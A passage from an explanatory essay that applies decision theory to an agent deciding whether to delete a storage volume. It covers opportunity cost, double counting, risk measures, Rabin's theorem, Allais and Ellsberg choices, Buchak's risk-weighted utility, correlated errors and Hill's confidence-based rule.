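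If an operator says only that data safety is "very important", the agent might increase the weight on data safety or spend more effort on decisions that affect data. As before, a weight of 10 on data loss would lead the agent to ask the owner about the first volume. If the agent interpreted the instruction as being about stakes, it would copy the first volume without asking and ask about the second instead. Higher stakes may also require better evidence, but that depends on what confidence adds to probability.

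### Opportunity cost, who pays, and double counting

An action's price may be only a small part of its cost. Opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the same resource. Suppose copying the volume would occupy the agent for half an hour, and another system's backup has just failed. Repairing that backup within the half hour is worth 120 points. Copying still costs only 5 points of storage, but it now prevents the repair, so its score drops from 89 to −31. Asking takes a minute, and the agent can repair the backup while it waits for a reply, so asking still scores 68. An agent that counted only prices would still score copying at 89 and choose it.

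An agent can subtract the value of a missed opportunity from an option's score or list the opportunity as a rival option, but it should not do both. If the repair were worth 80 points, copying would be the better use of the half hour because it is worth 89. An agent that subtracted the repair's 80 points from copying and also listed the repair as an option would compare 9 with 80 and choose the repair.

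Who bears a cost also matters. The company pays for the storage, but the owner spends her time answering questions. If the operator judges the agent only by the cloud bill, asking appears free and scores 98, so the agent asks about every volume. Asking about a hundred volumes would take 3,000 points' worth of the owner's attention and add nothing to the bill. Recording who bears each cost next to its amount would make this easier to notice.

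Double counting can also happen when a utility already includes a cost. Suppose the owner sets utilities by comparing complete outcomes, and values "space freed after asking me" at 70 because she has already subtracted 30 for the interruption. An agent that subtracts the 30 again undervalues asking. For a volume with a 20% chance of being in use, asking should score 50 and copying 35. With the interruption counted twice, asking scores only 20, so the agent copies and deletes a volume that somebody may need.

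The Government Analysis Function recommends keeping costs separate from benefits and comparing the two only at the end. Benefits with a monetary value go into the cost analysis and stay out of the benefit scores, so they aren't counted twice. An article in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, warns against another kind of double counting, which is scoring both an objective and the means to it. For example, an agent that gave points for the number of backups and for the safety of the data would count each backup twice.

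### Ratios and differences

Dividing benefit by cost can rank options differently than subtracting cost from benefit. Suppose a small job has a benefit of 10 and a cost of 1, and a large job has a benefit of 100 and a cost of 50, all in the same units. The small job has the higher ratio of benefit to cost (10 versus 2), but the large job has the higher net benefit (50 versus 9).

| Job | Benefit | Cost | Benefit divided by cost | Benefit minus cost |
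|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Large | 100 | 50 | 2 | 50 |

If the agent can do only one of the jobs and has the budget for either, it should do the large one, which gains 90 more points for 49 more spent. Ranking by ratio puts the small job first because it leaves out how much each job achieves. The ratio of answer quality to tokens in the search controller's tests had the same defect.

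The Government Analysis Function gives two reasons not to use benefit-cost ratios for a choice like this. First, a benefit scale usually has an arbitrary zero. If the zero moves up by 9 points, the benefits become 1 and 91, and the ratios become 1 and 1.82, which reverses their order. The large job's advantage in net benefit stays at 41 points. Second, even when zero really means no benefit, a ratio leaves out how much the people deciding would pay for the extra benefit.

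Ratios are more useful when a fixed budget has to cover several jobs. With a budget of 50 points, the agent can do fifty small jobs for a total benefit of 500, or one large job for a benefit of 100. Each point spent on the large job could have produced a benefit of 10 on a small job, and the ratio reflects this opportunity cost.

An owner's attention can also be a fixed budget. Suppose she can spare 60 points' worth today. A question about a customer archive would gain 150 points and use all 60. Two other questions, about volumes too large to copy, would each gain 80 and use 30. The archive question has the largest net benefit, at 90 compared with 50 for each volume question, but the two volume questions together gain 160 for the same attention. Their ratio of gain to attention is also higher, at 2.67 compared with 2.5.

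Choosing by ratio can still fail when jobs are large relative to the budget. If the agent has a budget of 50 points and only one small job and one large job to choose from, it does the small job first, and the remaining 49 points are too few for the large one. It gains 10 points when it could have gained 100. The Government Analysis Function therefore suggests using an optimisation program, which usually makes better use of the whole budget.

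## Whether risk is more than probability times harm

Even with the right weights and costs, deleting the storage volume immediately scores 18, the same as tidying the log folder. Most owners would call the deletion riskier. Its score already includes the 80 points of expected loss, so the question is whether anything else should count against it.

The European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The definition gives no formula, and people usually multiply the two or look them up on a grid called a risk matrix. The European Parliament's negotiating text, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, also defined "significant risk", which depended on how long the effects would last and whether they could affect one person or many.

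Multiplying probability by harm can give very different losses the same score. An even chance of losing 160 points, a 2% chance of losing 4,000 and a one-in-5,000 chance of losing 400,000 all have an expected loss of 80 points. A company with 100,000 points in reserve could easily absorb a loss of 160, but a loss of 400,000 would bankrupt it. If risk means exposure to bad outcomes, these cases differ in risk even though their expected losses are equal.

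### Averaging the worst cases

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical outcome lies from the average. It is 574 for deletion and 0 for tidying. But it counts outcomes above the average the same way as outcomes below it. A gamble with a 98% chance of losing 64 points and a 2% chance of gaining 4,036 also has an average of 18 and a standard deviation of 574, yet it can't lose more than 64.

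Conditional value at risk looks only at the bad end. It is the average result over a chosen share of the worst cases. For the worst 5% of deletions, 2 percentage points are cases where the volume was in use, and the other 3 are ordinary successes:

(0.02 × −4,000 + 0.03 × 100) / 0.05 = −1,540

Tidying always gives 18, so its average over the worst 5% is also 18. An older measure, value at risk, uses only the result at the edge of the worst 5%. For deletion that result is a gain of 100, so the measure does not reflect the loss.

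| Action | Worst 2% | Worst 5% | Worst 20% | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | −4,000 | −1,540 | −310 | 18 |
| Tidy the log folder | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Copy, then delete | −205 | −25 | 65 | 89 |
| Ask, then delete if unused | −30 | 30 | 60 | 68 |

The best action depends on the share, so someone has to choose the share and defend that choice. Tidying ranks first if the share is below about 3.8%, asking from there to 16%, and copying above that. The measure also ignores all outcomes outside the share. With a share of 2%, deletion would score −4,000 even if freeing the space were worth a million points.

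### Risk as the shape of utility

Economists have a standard reason for not adding any such measure to the score, which is that the utilities already reflect a dislike of risk. Bernoulli's pauper turns down the gamble because each extra ducat is worth less to him than the one before. On a graph of utility against wealth, this makes the curve flatten as it rises. Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt measured the curvature at a level of wealth x by

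A(x) = −u″(x) / u′(x)

Here u′ is the slope of the curve and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. A straight line has zero curvature, so someone whose curve is straight cares only about the average outcome.

Suppose the points in the example are sums of money and the company's utility is the logarithm of its wealth, for which A(x) is 1/x. To a company with a million points, deleting the volume is worth about as much as a certain gain of 17.8, almost the full 18. To a company with 5,000 points, it is as bad as a certain loss of about 64, so the small company should tidy the folder instead.

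If the owner set her utilities by comparing outcomes with gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows, the 4,000 already includes her dislike of risk. Deletion and tidying are then equally good for her, and subtracting a penalty for the worst outcomes would count that dislike twice. If the 4,000 is an accountant's estimate of what the data would cost to replace, it leaves out her dislike of risk, and the agent should convert it to utility before multiplying it by a probability.

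### Rabin's theorem

The curvature of a utility function explains caution well when losses are large compared with a person's wealth, but it can't explain caution about modest losses. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Rabin, 1999) shows this by considering a person who maximises the expected utility of her wealth and never values an extra dollar more than the one before. It proves that if she would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 however rich she was, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum.

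A smaller bet shows why. If she refuses an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11, the $11 is worth no more to her than the $10. The last dollar gained is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as the first of the ten she already has. If she would still refuse the bet when $21 richer, the value of a dollar falls by at least another eleventh, and so on for every further $21. After about $1,000, an extra dollar is worth at most 1% of what it was. At that rate, even unlimited gains add only a limited amount of utility, and a large enough loss outweighs them.

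Every bet in the table has an even chance of winning or losing. If she refuses one of the smaller bets at every level of wealth, she must also refuse the larger bets listed with it.

| Bet she always refuses | If she could lose $600, she refuses to gain | If she could lose $1,000 | If she could lose $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose $100 or gain $101 | $600 | $1,010 | Any sum |
| Lose $100 or gain $105 | $730 | $1,570 | Any sum |
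| Lose $100 or gain $110 | $990 | Any sum | Any sum |
| Lose $100 or gain $125 | Any sum | Any sum | Any sum |

Absurd results also follow if someone refuses a small bet only below some level of wealth. If she turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever she has less than $350,000, then when she has $340,000 she must also turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

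If an operator makes an agent's utility curve so concave that the agent always refuses an even chance of losing 10 points or gaining 11, the agent will also refuse an even chance of losing 100 points or gaining a billion.

Cox and Sadiraj reply that the problem affects the utility of wealth but not the utility of income, according to Schechter (2006), a paper also called *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*. An agent that scores every job from zero uses something like income. But its attitude to risk then depends on where one job ends and the next begins, and that boundary is often arbitrary for an agent that works all day.

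Rabin's theorem leaves two possibilities. Caution about modest stakes may be a mistake, in which case an agent should go by average outcomes unless a loss would seriously hurt its owner. Or such caution may be reasonable and come from something other than the curvature of the utility function. *On Risk and Rationality* (2014) treats the theorem as motivation for theories that take the second view. The theorem doesn't clearly favour those theories, because similar arguments apply to theories other than expected utility, as *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows.

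### The Allais choices

In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais published the best-known case for a separate attitude to risk. We can present it as a lottery with 100 tickets in which you hold one ticket, drawn at random.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |
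| D | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |

Most people prefer A to B, and many of them also prefer C to D. No utilities for the three prizes can produce both preferences. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Without those tickets, A is identical to D and B is identical to C. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, the counterpart of the independence axiom for states of the world, states in which two options give the same result should not affect the choice between them. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer D to C.

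People who make the Allais choices have a reason for them. Option A guarantees a million, and choosing B gives up that guarantee. With either C or D you will probably get nothing, so you may as well try for the larger prize.

### Buchak's alternative

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory, risk-weighted expected utility, that permits these preferences. Her *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* describes three attitudes behind a choice: how much a person values each outcome, how likely she thinks it is, and how much weight she gives to what happens in the worse cases.

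The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

The outcomes are ordered from worst (u₁) to best, and p₂ is the chance of an outcome at least as good as u₂. If r(p) = p, the total is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's running example is r(p) = p², which gives each improvement less weight than its probability. The total is then what you would get on average if you played the gamble twice and kept the worse result.

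*Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg, 2017) applies the theory to the Allais choices, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. A scores 1 and B scores 0.9901, while C scores 0.02 and D scores 0.0121, so the theory recommends A over B and C over D.

For the storage volume, the worst outcome of deletion is −4,000, and there is a 0.98 chance of doing 4,100 points better:

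−4,000 + 0.98² × 4,100 = −4,000 + 0.9604 × 4,100 ≈ −62

Tidying still scores 18, so the tie is broken. Copying scores 83 and still ranks above asking, which scores 66. The extra caution counts against immediate deletion but doesn't change what the agent should do when copying is available.

Raising the estimated chance of use from 2% to 3.96% would also give −62. Buchak's method leaves the estimate alone and puts the extra caution in the risk function, r. But setting r to p² is very cautious. Thoma and Weisberg point out that someone who uses p² and values each dollar equally would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

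Buchak's theory doesn't require such caution. Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that she accepts that maximising expected utility is sufficient for rational preferences and denies only that it is necessary. An owner who wants an agent to use a different r has to choose it, just as she would have to choose what share of the worst outcomes a tail average covers.

Richard Pettigrew proposed that expected utility could reproduce Buchak's rankings if each outcome's utility also depended on the gamble it belongs to. Buchak replied that the resulting utilities make little sense. In her example, outcomes with utilities of 3, 5 and 6 get new values of 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome becomes the worst. Subtracting 3 from each original utility should not affect how the outcomes rank, but it gives new values of 0, 2.2 and 1.2, which put them in a different order.

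Pettigrew also showed that risk-weighted scores are less accurate than expected utilities as estimates of how options will turn out. Buchak accepts this as a drawback, but argues that a decision theory should rank options and need not forecast their results. An operator who compared the agent's scores with its records would find that deletions that each scored −62 gained about 18 points on average.

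### Refusing free information

*Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (Briggs, 2015) argues that preferences like these lead to bad decisions when choices come in sequence. The Allais lottery, with the same utilities and r(p) = p², shows how. Before you choose between A and B, someone offers to tell you whether your ticket is in the group from 12 to 100, and to give you a small bonus worth 0.001 for listening.

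If you learn that your ticket is between 1 and 11, option B offers a 10/11 chance of $5 million. You would take B, because it scores (10/11)² × 2, or 1.65, and A scores 1. If your ticket is in the other group, A and B pay the same. So you can foresee that accepting the offer leads to B plus the bonus, which scores 0.9911 before you learn your group. You refuse, because refusing leads to A, which scores 1. But you could have accepted the offer, chosen A anyway and been better off with every ticket.

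Buchak's answer depends on how the person plans. A naive chooser takes whatever looks best at each moment, which Buchak agrees can be irrational. A resolute chooser adopts the plan "accept the bonus, then take A" and sticks to it, so she loses nothing. A sophisticated chooser treats her later choice as a fact to predict, as in the example. Buchak argues that A plus the bonus is not open to her, because she can't choose it at any single moment. Briggs replies that it is open to her, since she could take every step that leads to it. Buchak concedes that anyone who accepts her theory can't combine sophisticated choice with the view that standards of rationality apply to a person over time.

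A software agent can choose resolutely if it stores its plan and keeps following it when new information arrives. The designer then has to distinguish information the plan allowed for from information that should change the plan. For example, an agent that discovers a customer's name on a volume should not delete the volume merely because it had planned to.

### How much to put in an outcome

Another objection is that risk-weighted utility depends on how we group outcomes. Winning a million dollars, for example, covers many possible outcomes, since the winner may fall ill, lose the money or live happily. Replacing these possibilities with their average doesn't change a gamble's expected utility, but similar grouping can change its risk-weighted utility. In Thoma and Weisberg's example, a gamble with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2 scores 5/9 with r(p) = p². If we merge the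 lower two outcomes and give them their own risk-weighted value of 1/4, the gamble scores 4/9.

Buchak accepts that her theory applies only to fully described outcomes. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replaced each Allais prize with a bell curve of ways life could go, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the scale where a million dollars adds 1. With r(p) = p², option A then scored 0.887 and B scored 0.900, so the theory no longer recommended A. They tried powers of p from 1 to 10, and none recovered both Allais preferences. With a standard deviation of 0.1, powers from 2.05 to almost 2.9 did recover them, but a spread that narrow implies near-certainty that life with the million would be better than life without it.

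Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, argues for lopsided curves instead of bell curves, because a million dollars mainly makes the worst outcomes less likely. If the curves are lopsided and $5 million is worth only 1.3 times as much as $1 million, p² produces the Allais choices at standard deviations up to 0.17. She also argues that people in a thought experiment take the prizes at face value, so the simple version is the right one for testing their reasoning. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, dispute both replies.

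The evidence on why people make the Allais choices is thin. Buchak cites a 1968 study by MacCrimmon in which about 40% of the subjects in each of two experiments made them. When asked which of two prepared arguments was more logical, 80% of all subjects in one experiment and 50% in the other picked the argument for the Allais choices. In a 2003 study by Oliver with health outcomes, 14 of 38 people made the Allais choices, and seven of the 14 explained both choices. Of those seven, two gave reasons that fit Buchak's theory, two seemed to judge losses against a shifting starting point, and three combined both kinds of reasoning. James Joyce, another critic, thinks it is irrational to shift the starting point. An owner's Allais choices alone are therefore weak evidence that she wants her agent to use Buchak's formula.

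A storage agent faces this grouping problem because "volume in use" covers anything from an afternoon's repairs to a permanent loss, and the agent can't just use the average of those outcomes. Buchak points out that outcomes can still be grouped if every outcome in one group is worse than every outcome in the other. The agent can then work out each group's contribution separately. It could therefore consider the ways a deletion might go wrong apart from the ways it might go right, but it couldn't group the cases by the age of the volume.

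### Averages over many deletions

Supporters of expected utility can also reply that an agent rarely makes just one such decision. Suppose it deletes 10,000 volumes, each with the figures in the example, and that errors on different volumes are unrelated. The expected total is 180,000 points and the standard deviation is about 57,400. The chance of losing points overall is roughly one in a thousand, so the average is a good guide to the result.

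Risk-weighted utility leads to almost the same decision here. With r(p) = p², a single deletion scores −62, but a package of 10,000 scores about 147,600. Adding one more deletion to the package raises the score by about 16, close to the ordinary expected utility of 18. An agent that applied Buchak's formula to each deletion separately would refuse them all, even though the package scores very well under the same formula.

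The economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200 but said he would accept a hundred such bets, which together have only about a one in 2,300 chance of losing money. As Rabin explains, Samuelson proved in 1963 that someone who maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet over a wide enough range of wealth must also refuse the hundred. Expected utility theory therefore implies that the colleague should change one of his answers, while Buchak's theory can account for both.

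Averages are a poor guide if the company can't survive a run of losses. With 10,000 points in reserve, it has roughly a 30% chance of running out at some point, even though errors are unrelated and each deletion produces a gain on average. Three early mistakes would use up the reserve before later gains could rebuild it.

They also fail when errors are shared, as with the fifty volumes that all belonged to one service. Copies of one model, given the same instructions, may make the same mistake. For example, they might all treat a volume as unused because nobody has read it for 60 days, when the company reads its archives once a quarter. Adding deletions then no longer reduces the risk per deletion. If the 2% chance of error is a chance that the model is wrong about all 10,000 volumes at once, the expected total is still 180,000 points, but the company has a 2% chance of losing 40 million.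 The standard deviation is now 5.74 million, and p² gives the package a score of about −624,000.

Errors need only a slight connection to spoil the averaging. For n deletions with the same correlation ρ between the results of every pair, the standard deviation of the total is

574 × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

With 10,000 deletions and a correlation of 0.01, this comes to about 577,000, more than three times the expected gain. An operator would struggle to detect a correlation that small from ordinary records, especially if the shared mistake has not happened yet.

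An advantage of shared errors is that a small trial can reveal them. Suppose the model is wrong about either all the volumes or none, and the agent deletes 100 and waits long enough for somebody to notice a loss. If the model is wrong, the company loses 400,000 points and the agent stops. If it is right, the agent deletes the rest. The trial raises the expected total from 180,000 to 972,000, before subtracting any cost of waiting. If errors were unrelated and the 2% error rate were already well established, the same trial would add almost nothing.

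## Whether confidence adds anything to probability

A trial run is much more useful when the estimated 2% error rate rests on little evidence, because a few results could then change the estimate completely. The same results would barely change an estimate based on long experience.

Confidence here means how well supported an estimate is, whereas in machine learning it means a probability. The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence for it. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always increases the weight.

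### Two records behind the same 2%

Suppose one agent examines 50 similar volumes and finds 1 in use, and another examines 10,000 and finds 200 in use. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate of use in at least 95% of samples.

| Record | 95% interval for the chance of use | Score for deleting at once across the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in use out of 50 | 0.05% to 11% | 98 down to −337 |
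| 200 in use out of 10,000 | 1.7% to 2.3% | 29 down to 6 |

Deleting the volume at once is better than leaving it alone only if the chance of use is below 2.44%, the break-even point set by the costs of the two possible mistakes. The interval from the long record lies entirely below that point. The interval from the short record extends to more than four times that point, so deletion could easily be the worse choice, yet both agents give it the same score of 18.

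Suppose two agents are deciding whether to delete a storage volume. One is sure that 2% of such volumes are in use, and the other thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0% or 4%. A Bayesian, who expresses all uncertainty as probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives, would say that both are right to delete it. Deletion scores 100 if the rate is 0% and −64 if it is 4%, so the second agent's average is 18, the same as the first agent's score. The two match because the score falls by the same amount for every extra percentage point, so only the average rate matters when an agent is making one choice and has nothing left to learn.

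However, thin evidence may already have affected that mean, because a Bayesian combines the record with what she believed beforehand. If she began by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, she would put the chance of use at 2/52, or 3.8%, after the short record, and deletion would score −58. After the long record she would put it at 2.01%, and deletion would still score about 18. If she already knew that few companies keep live data on such volumes, her estimate after the short record would be lower than 3.8%. The calculations below assume that both agents arrive at exactly 2% and revise it by simple proportions.

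### What finding out is worth

If the agent would otherwise delete the volume immediately, the owner's answer is worth 80 points, or 50 after subtracting 30 for her attention. These values are the same whether the 2% estimate came from 50 volumes or 10,000.

Examining more volumes gives the agent information about the rate, not about this particular volume. It is worth doing only if the results could push the estimate past 2.44% and so change the decision. Suppose copying isn't possible and the agent with the short record examines 50 more volumes before deciding.

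| In use among the 50 | Chance | New estimate | What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 1% | Deletes | 59 |
| One | 25.3% | 2% | Deletes | 18 |
| Two or more | 25.3% | 3% or more | Leaves the volume alone | 0 |

The average score is 33.7, so the extra checks are worth about 15.7 points before subtracting the effort they take. Checking just one more volume is worth 1.2 points. The extra checks are worth almost nothing to the agent with the long record, because it would change its decision only after finding at least 46 more volumes in a row in use.

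No amount of this research could replace the owner's answer. Knowing the exact rate would be worth only about 24 points to the agent with the short record, because it still would not know whether this volume was one of the exceptions. But the agent can reuse the rate, so if it had a hundred such volumes to decide about, the 50 checks would be worth about 1,575 points in total.

If the agent can copy the volume first, the extra checks lose nearly all their value, even with the short record. Copying remains the best action until the chance that the volume is in use exceeds 12.5%. The new estimate would exceed that threshold only if at least 12 of the 50 volumes were in use, and the probability of that is less than one in 5,000. An agent with an easy and safe option can therefore often ignore how well supported its estimate is.

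None of this requires a separate term for confidence. A supporter of a single number can list "examine 50 more volumes, then decide" as another option and calculate its expected utility. But the agent has to store the size of the record along with the 2%, because it needs both to work out what the checks are worth.

### Ellsberg's urn

Some people want confidence to count even when nothing more can be learned. Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known cases in 1961. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) presents one of them, in which an urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown mixture. Someone will draw one ball, and each bet pays the amount shown.

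| Bet | Black (40 balls) | Red (0 to 80 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Ellsberg argued that a reasonable person may prefer bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3. Bet 1 wins on exactly 40 balls and bet 4 on exactly 80, while bets 2 and 3 win on an unknown number. But no assignment of probabilities fits both preferences. Preferring bet 1 to bet 2 implies that black is more likely than red. Bets 3 and 4 pay the same on yellow, so preferring bet 4 to bet 3 implies that red is more likely than black. Like the Allais choices, this pattern violates Savage's sure-thing principle.

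Economists call the missing information ambiguity, and Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) survey the many models of aversion to it. Experiments have generally found this aversion when people stand to gain, but some studies of losses have found the opposite, so the experiments are an uncertain guide for an agent whose main concern is losing data.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the most popular model in 1989. In it, a person scores each option by its lowest expected utility across all the probabilities that the evidence allows. If the chance of red can be anywhere from 0 to two thirds, the four bets score 3.33, 0, 3.33 and 6.67, which matches Ellsberg's preferences. An agent can apply the same rule to the storage volume by letting the chance of use be anything in the 95% interval.

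| Action | Score at 2% | Lowest score, short record | Lowest score, long record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 18 | −337 | 6 |
| Tidy the log folder | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Copy, then delete | 89 | 63 | 88 |
| Ask, then delete if unused | 68 | 59 | 68 |

Copying still scores higher than asking with either record. Deletion drops below tidying with both records, and much further below with the short one. Someone still has to justify the 95% confidence level, because at 99% the intervals would be wider and deletion would score lower, even though the agent had learned nothing new.

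### Requiring more support when more is at stake

In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) makes the choice of confidence level depend on what could go wrong. In the paper's opening example, a regional governor must decide whether to permit a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. His experts disagree somewhat, but he accepts that the fumes have at most a one in 100,000 chance of reaching the fields, and he approves the factory. The project falls through, and someone proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same land. The chance that its pollen reaches the other fields is the same, but the benefits and the possible harm are both a thousand times larger.

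Multiplying every utility by a thousand can't change which option has the higher expected utility, so the governor should approve the second project as well. He hesitates because he trusted the estimate enough for the factory but not for this project. Hill thinks the hesitation is reasonable, on the principle that the larger the stakes, the more confidence a decision-maker needs in a probability judgement before using it.

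Suppose an urn holds a million balls, and the governor knows for certain that at least 990,000 are blue and at least one is red. His advisers estimate that at most ten are red, but they haven't counted. A small bet pays $10,000 on blue and loses $1 million on red. If he relies on their estimate, the small bet is worth at least $9,989.90, so he takes it. A large bet pays $10 million on blue and loses $1,000 million on red. For this bet he relies only on what he knows for certain, which allows up to a 1% chance of red. At a 1% chance, the large bet loses $100,000 on average, so he refuses it.

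Hill represents a person's beliefs by a nested family of sets of probabilities. A narrow set contains the best estimates, and wider sets contain everything the person can't rule out at higher levels of confidence. Confidence intervals at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels are one example. A function D, which Hill calls the cautiousness coefficient, assigns a set to each level of stakes, and the score for an option a is

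V(a) = the lowest value of Σ p(s) × u(a, s) over all p in D(stakes of a)

Here s is a possible state of the world and p(s) is its probability. Hill studies in detail the version in which an option's stakes depend on its worst possible outcome, and presents it as one reasonable choice among several.

Suppose the storage company lets the agent use its best estimate when the worst loss is below 1,000 points and requires it to use the 95% interval when the loss is higher. The agent has the short record and finds a small volume, for which the gain is 10 points and the loss 400. Deleting the small volume at once scores 1.8 on the best estimate, slightly better than leaving it alone. The original volume has the same ratio of gain to loss, but the agent must use the interval for it. Deleting it then scores −337, so the agent leaves it alone. With the long record, the agent would choose deletion over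 leaving the volume alone for both volumes.

The rule can also apply different probabilities to different options in one decision, which an owner comparing the scores needs to know. The worst result of copying first is −205, which is below the company's line, so copying keeps its score of 89, while the agent scores immediate deletion using the 11% end of the interval.

Hill argues that a governor who uses a more pessimistic probability because the loss is large holds the same beliefs in both decisions and changes only the confidence he demands. This looks like the mistake of raising an estimate "to be safe", which counts the loss twice, but under Hill's rule the evidence also limits the adjustment. The agent moves from 2% to 11% when its evidence covers 50 volumes, but only to 2.3% when it covers 10,000. An agent that pads its estimates has no reason to stop as its records improve.

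*Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) develops a version in which a person whose confidence doesn't match the stakes has no settled preference. A designer could have an agent hand the decision to its owner in such cases.

### Sequences of bets

Philosophers have debated whether a perfectly rational person could assign a range of probabilities to an event instead of a single one. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems wrong to say that the chance that the next item is toothpaste is exactly 54%, and more natural to say that it is between 10% and 80%.

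Elga argues that such ranges lead to bad choices. You give some claim a probability range of 10% to 80%, and somebody offers you two bets in a row. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. You know about both offers in advance and learn nothing between them. Taking both guarantees you a $5 gain, so refusing both is a mistake.

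With a single probability you could not make that mistake, because bet A is favourable below 60% and bet B above 40%, so at least one of them is always favourable. Your range runs from below 40% to above 60%, so many rules for choosing with ranges treat each bet as optional and allow you to refuse both. You could decide by the midpoint of the range, 45%, but you would then pay up to exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. Elga asks why evidence too vague to support an exact probability should support an exact price.

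Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defended scoring options by their lowest expected utility, and Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepted the defence. Someone who follows this rule and looks ahead sees that she would take bet B after taking bet A, because the two bets together guarantee the $5, and that she would refuse B after refusing A and gain nothing. She therefore takes A. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue more generally that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people whose probabilities are ranges can make reasonable sequences of choices.

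The defence requires the agent to look ahead. The lowest expected value is −$5 for bet A alone and −$7.50 for bet B alone. An agent that scores each offer separately, as many agents score each step of a task, would refuse both and miss the certain gain.

### Refusing to know

In the same correction, Elga notes that the rule can require people to pay to avoid relevant information. Buchak's theory had a similar problem. Al-Najjar and Weinstein use such avoidance of information, among other examples, to argue that Ellsberg's choices are mistakes.

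In one of their cases, a person will hear whether the ball is yellow. She wins 10 if it is, and otherwise bets on black or red. Beforehand she plans to bet on red, because that amounts to bet 4, which wins on exactly 80 balls. When she hears that the ball isn't yellow, she revises every probability in her range. The chance of black is now between one third and 1, and the chance of red is between 0 and two thirds. Black now has the better worst case, so she switches to it and ends up with bet 3.

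If she paid a small fee for this arrangement when she could have had bet 3 free, she is worse off whatever the colour. If she foresees the switch, she would rather fix her bet without hearing about yellow, so she turns down free information. She could instead force herself to follow the plan, but then irrelevant past spending can affect her choice. Suppose she can pay 3 to raise her prize for yellow from 0 to 10. When she learns that the ball is not yellow, she bets on red if she paid, but on black if the price was too high to pay, even though her information and the available prizes are the same in both cases, apart from the money already spent.

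Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these are trade-offs, not absurdities. A theory can have at most two of three features: allowing every attitude to ambiguity, making choices depend only on what is still possible, and guaranteeing that people carry out their plans. He agrees that someone who pays for a worse result is irrational. But in his view, the person who avoids hearing about yellow does so to keep control over her later choice, not because she dislikes information. If she could commit to a plan, the information could not hurt her, because she could plan to ignore it.

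The reply is somewhat convincing for a software agent that stores its plan and follows it, but less so for one that starts each session from the current facts, without a stored plan. The second agent would have a reason to avoid reading a log, which is strange for a system meant to check before it deletes.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer another explanation for Ellsberg's choices. In ordinary life, the person offering a bet often knows more than you do or can influence the odds, so avoiding bets with unknown odds is sensible. People then apply this habit to an urn that nobody is manipulating. On this account, an agent should be wary of thin evidence when someone could have arranged it, for example by renaming a live volume "old-test", and should otherwise go by the mean probability.

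In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) nevertheless concede that Bayesian method doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. For the agent with the short record, the choice between deleting the volume and leaving it alone depends on whether it starts from 2% or 3.8%, and Bayesian method alone doesn't determine the starting point.

*Updating confidence in beliefs* (Hill, 2022) addresses the complaint that theories of this kind lack a sensible way to learn. When new information arrives, Hill's rule keeps the conditional beliefs a person holds with more confidence and gives up only those she holds with less. It therefore remains disputed whether confidence should affect a choice, apart from its bearing on what can still be learned. The case for storing the size of the record is stronger, because a Bayesian needs it too.

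### How institutions report the two

On the climate panel's two scales, the likelihood that a volume is in use would be "very unlikely" for both records, but their confidence levels would differ.

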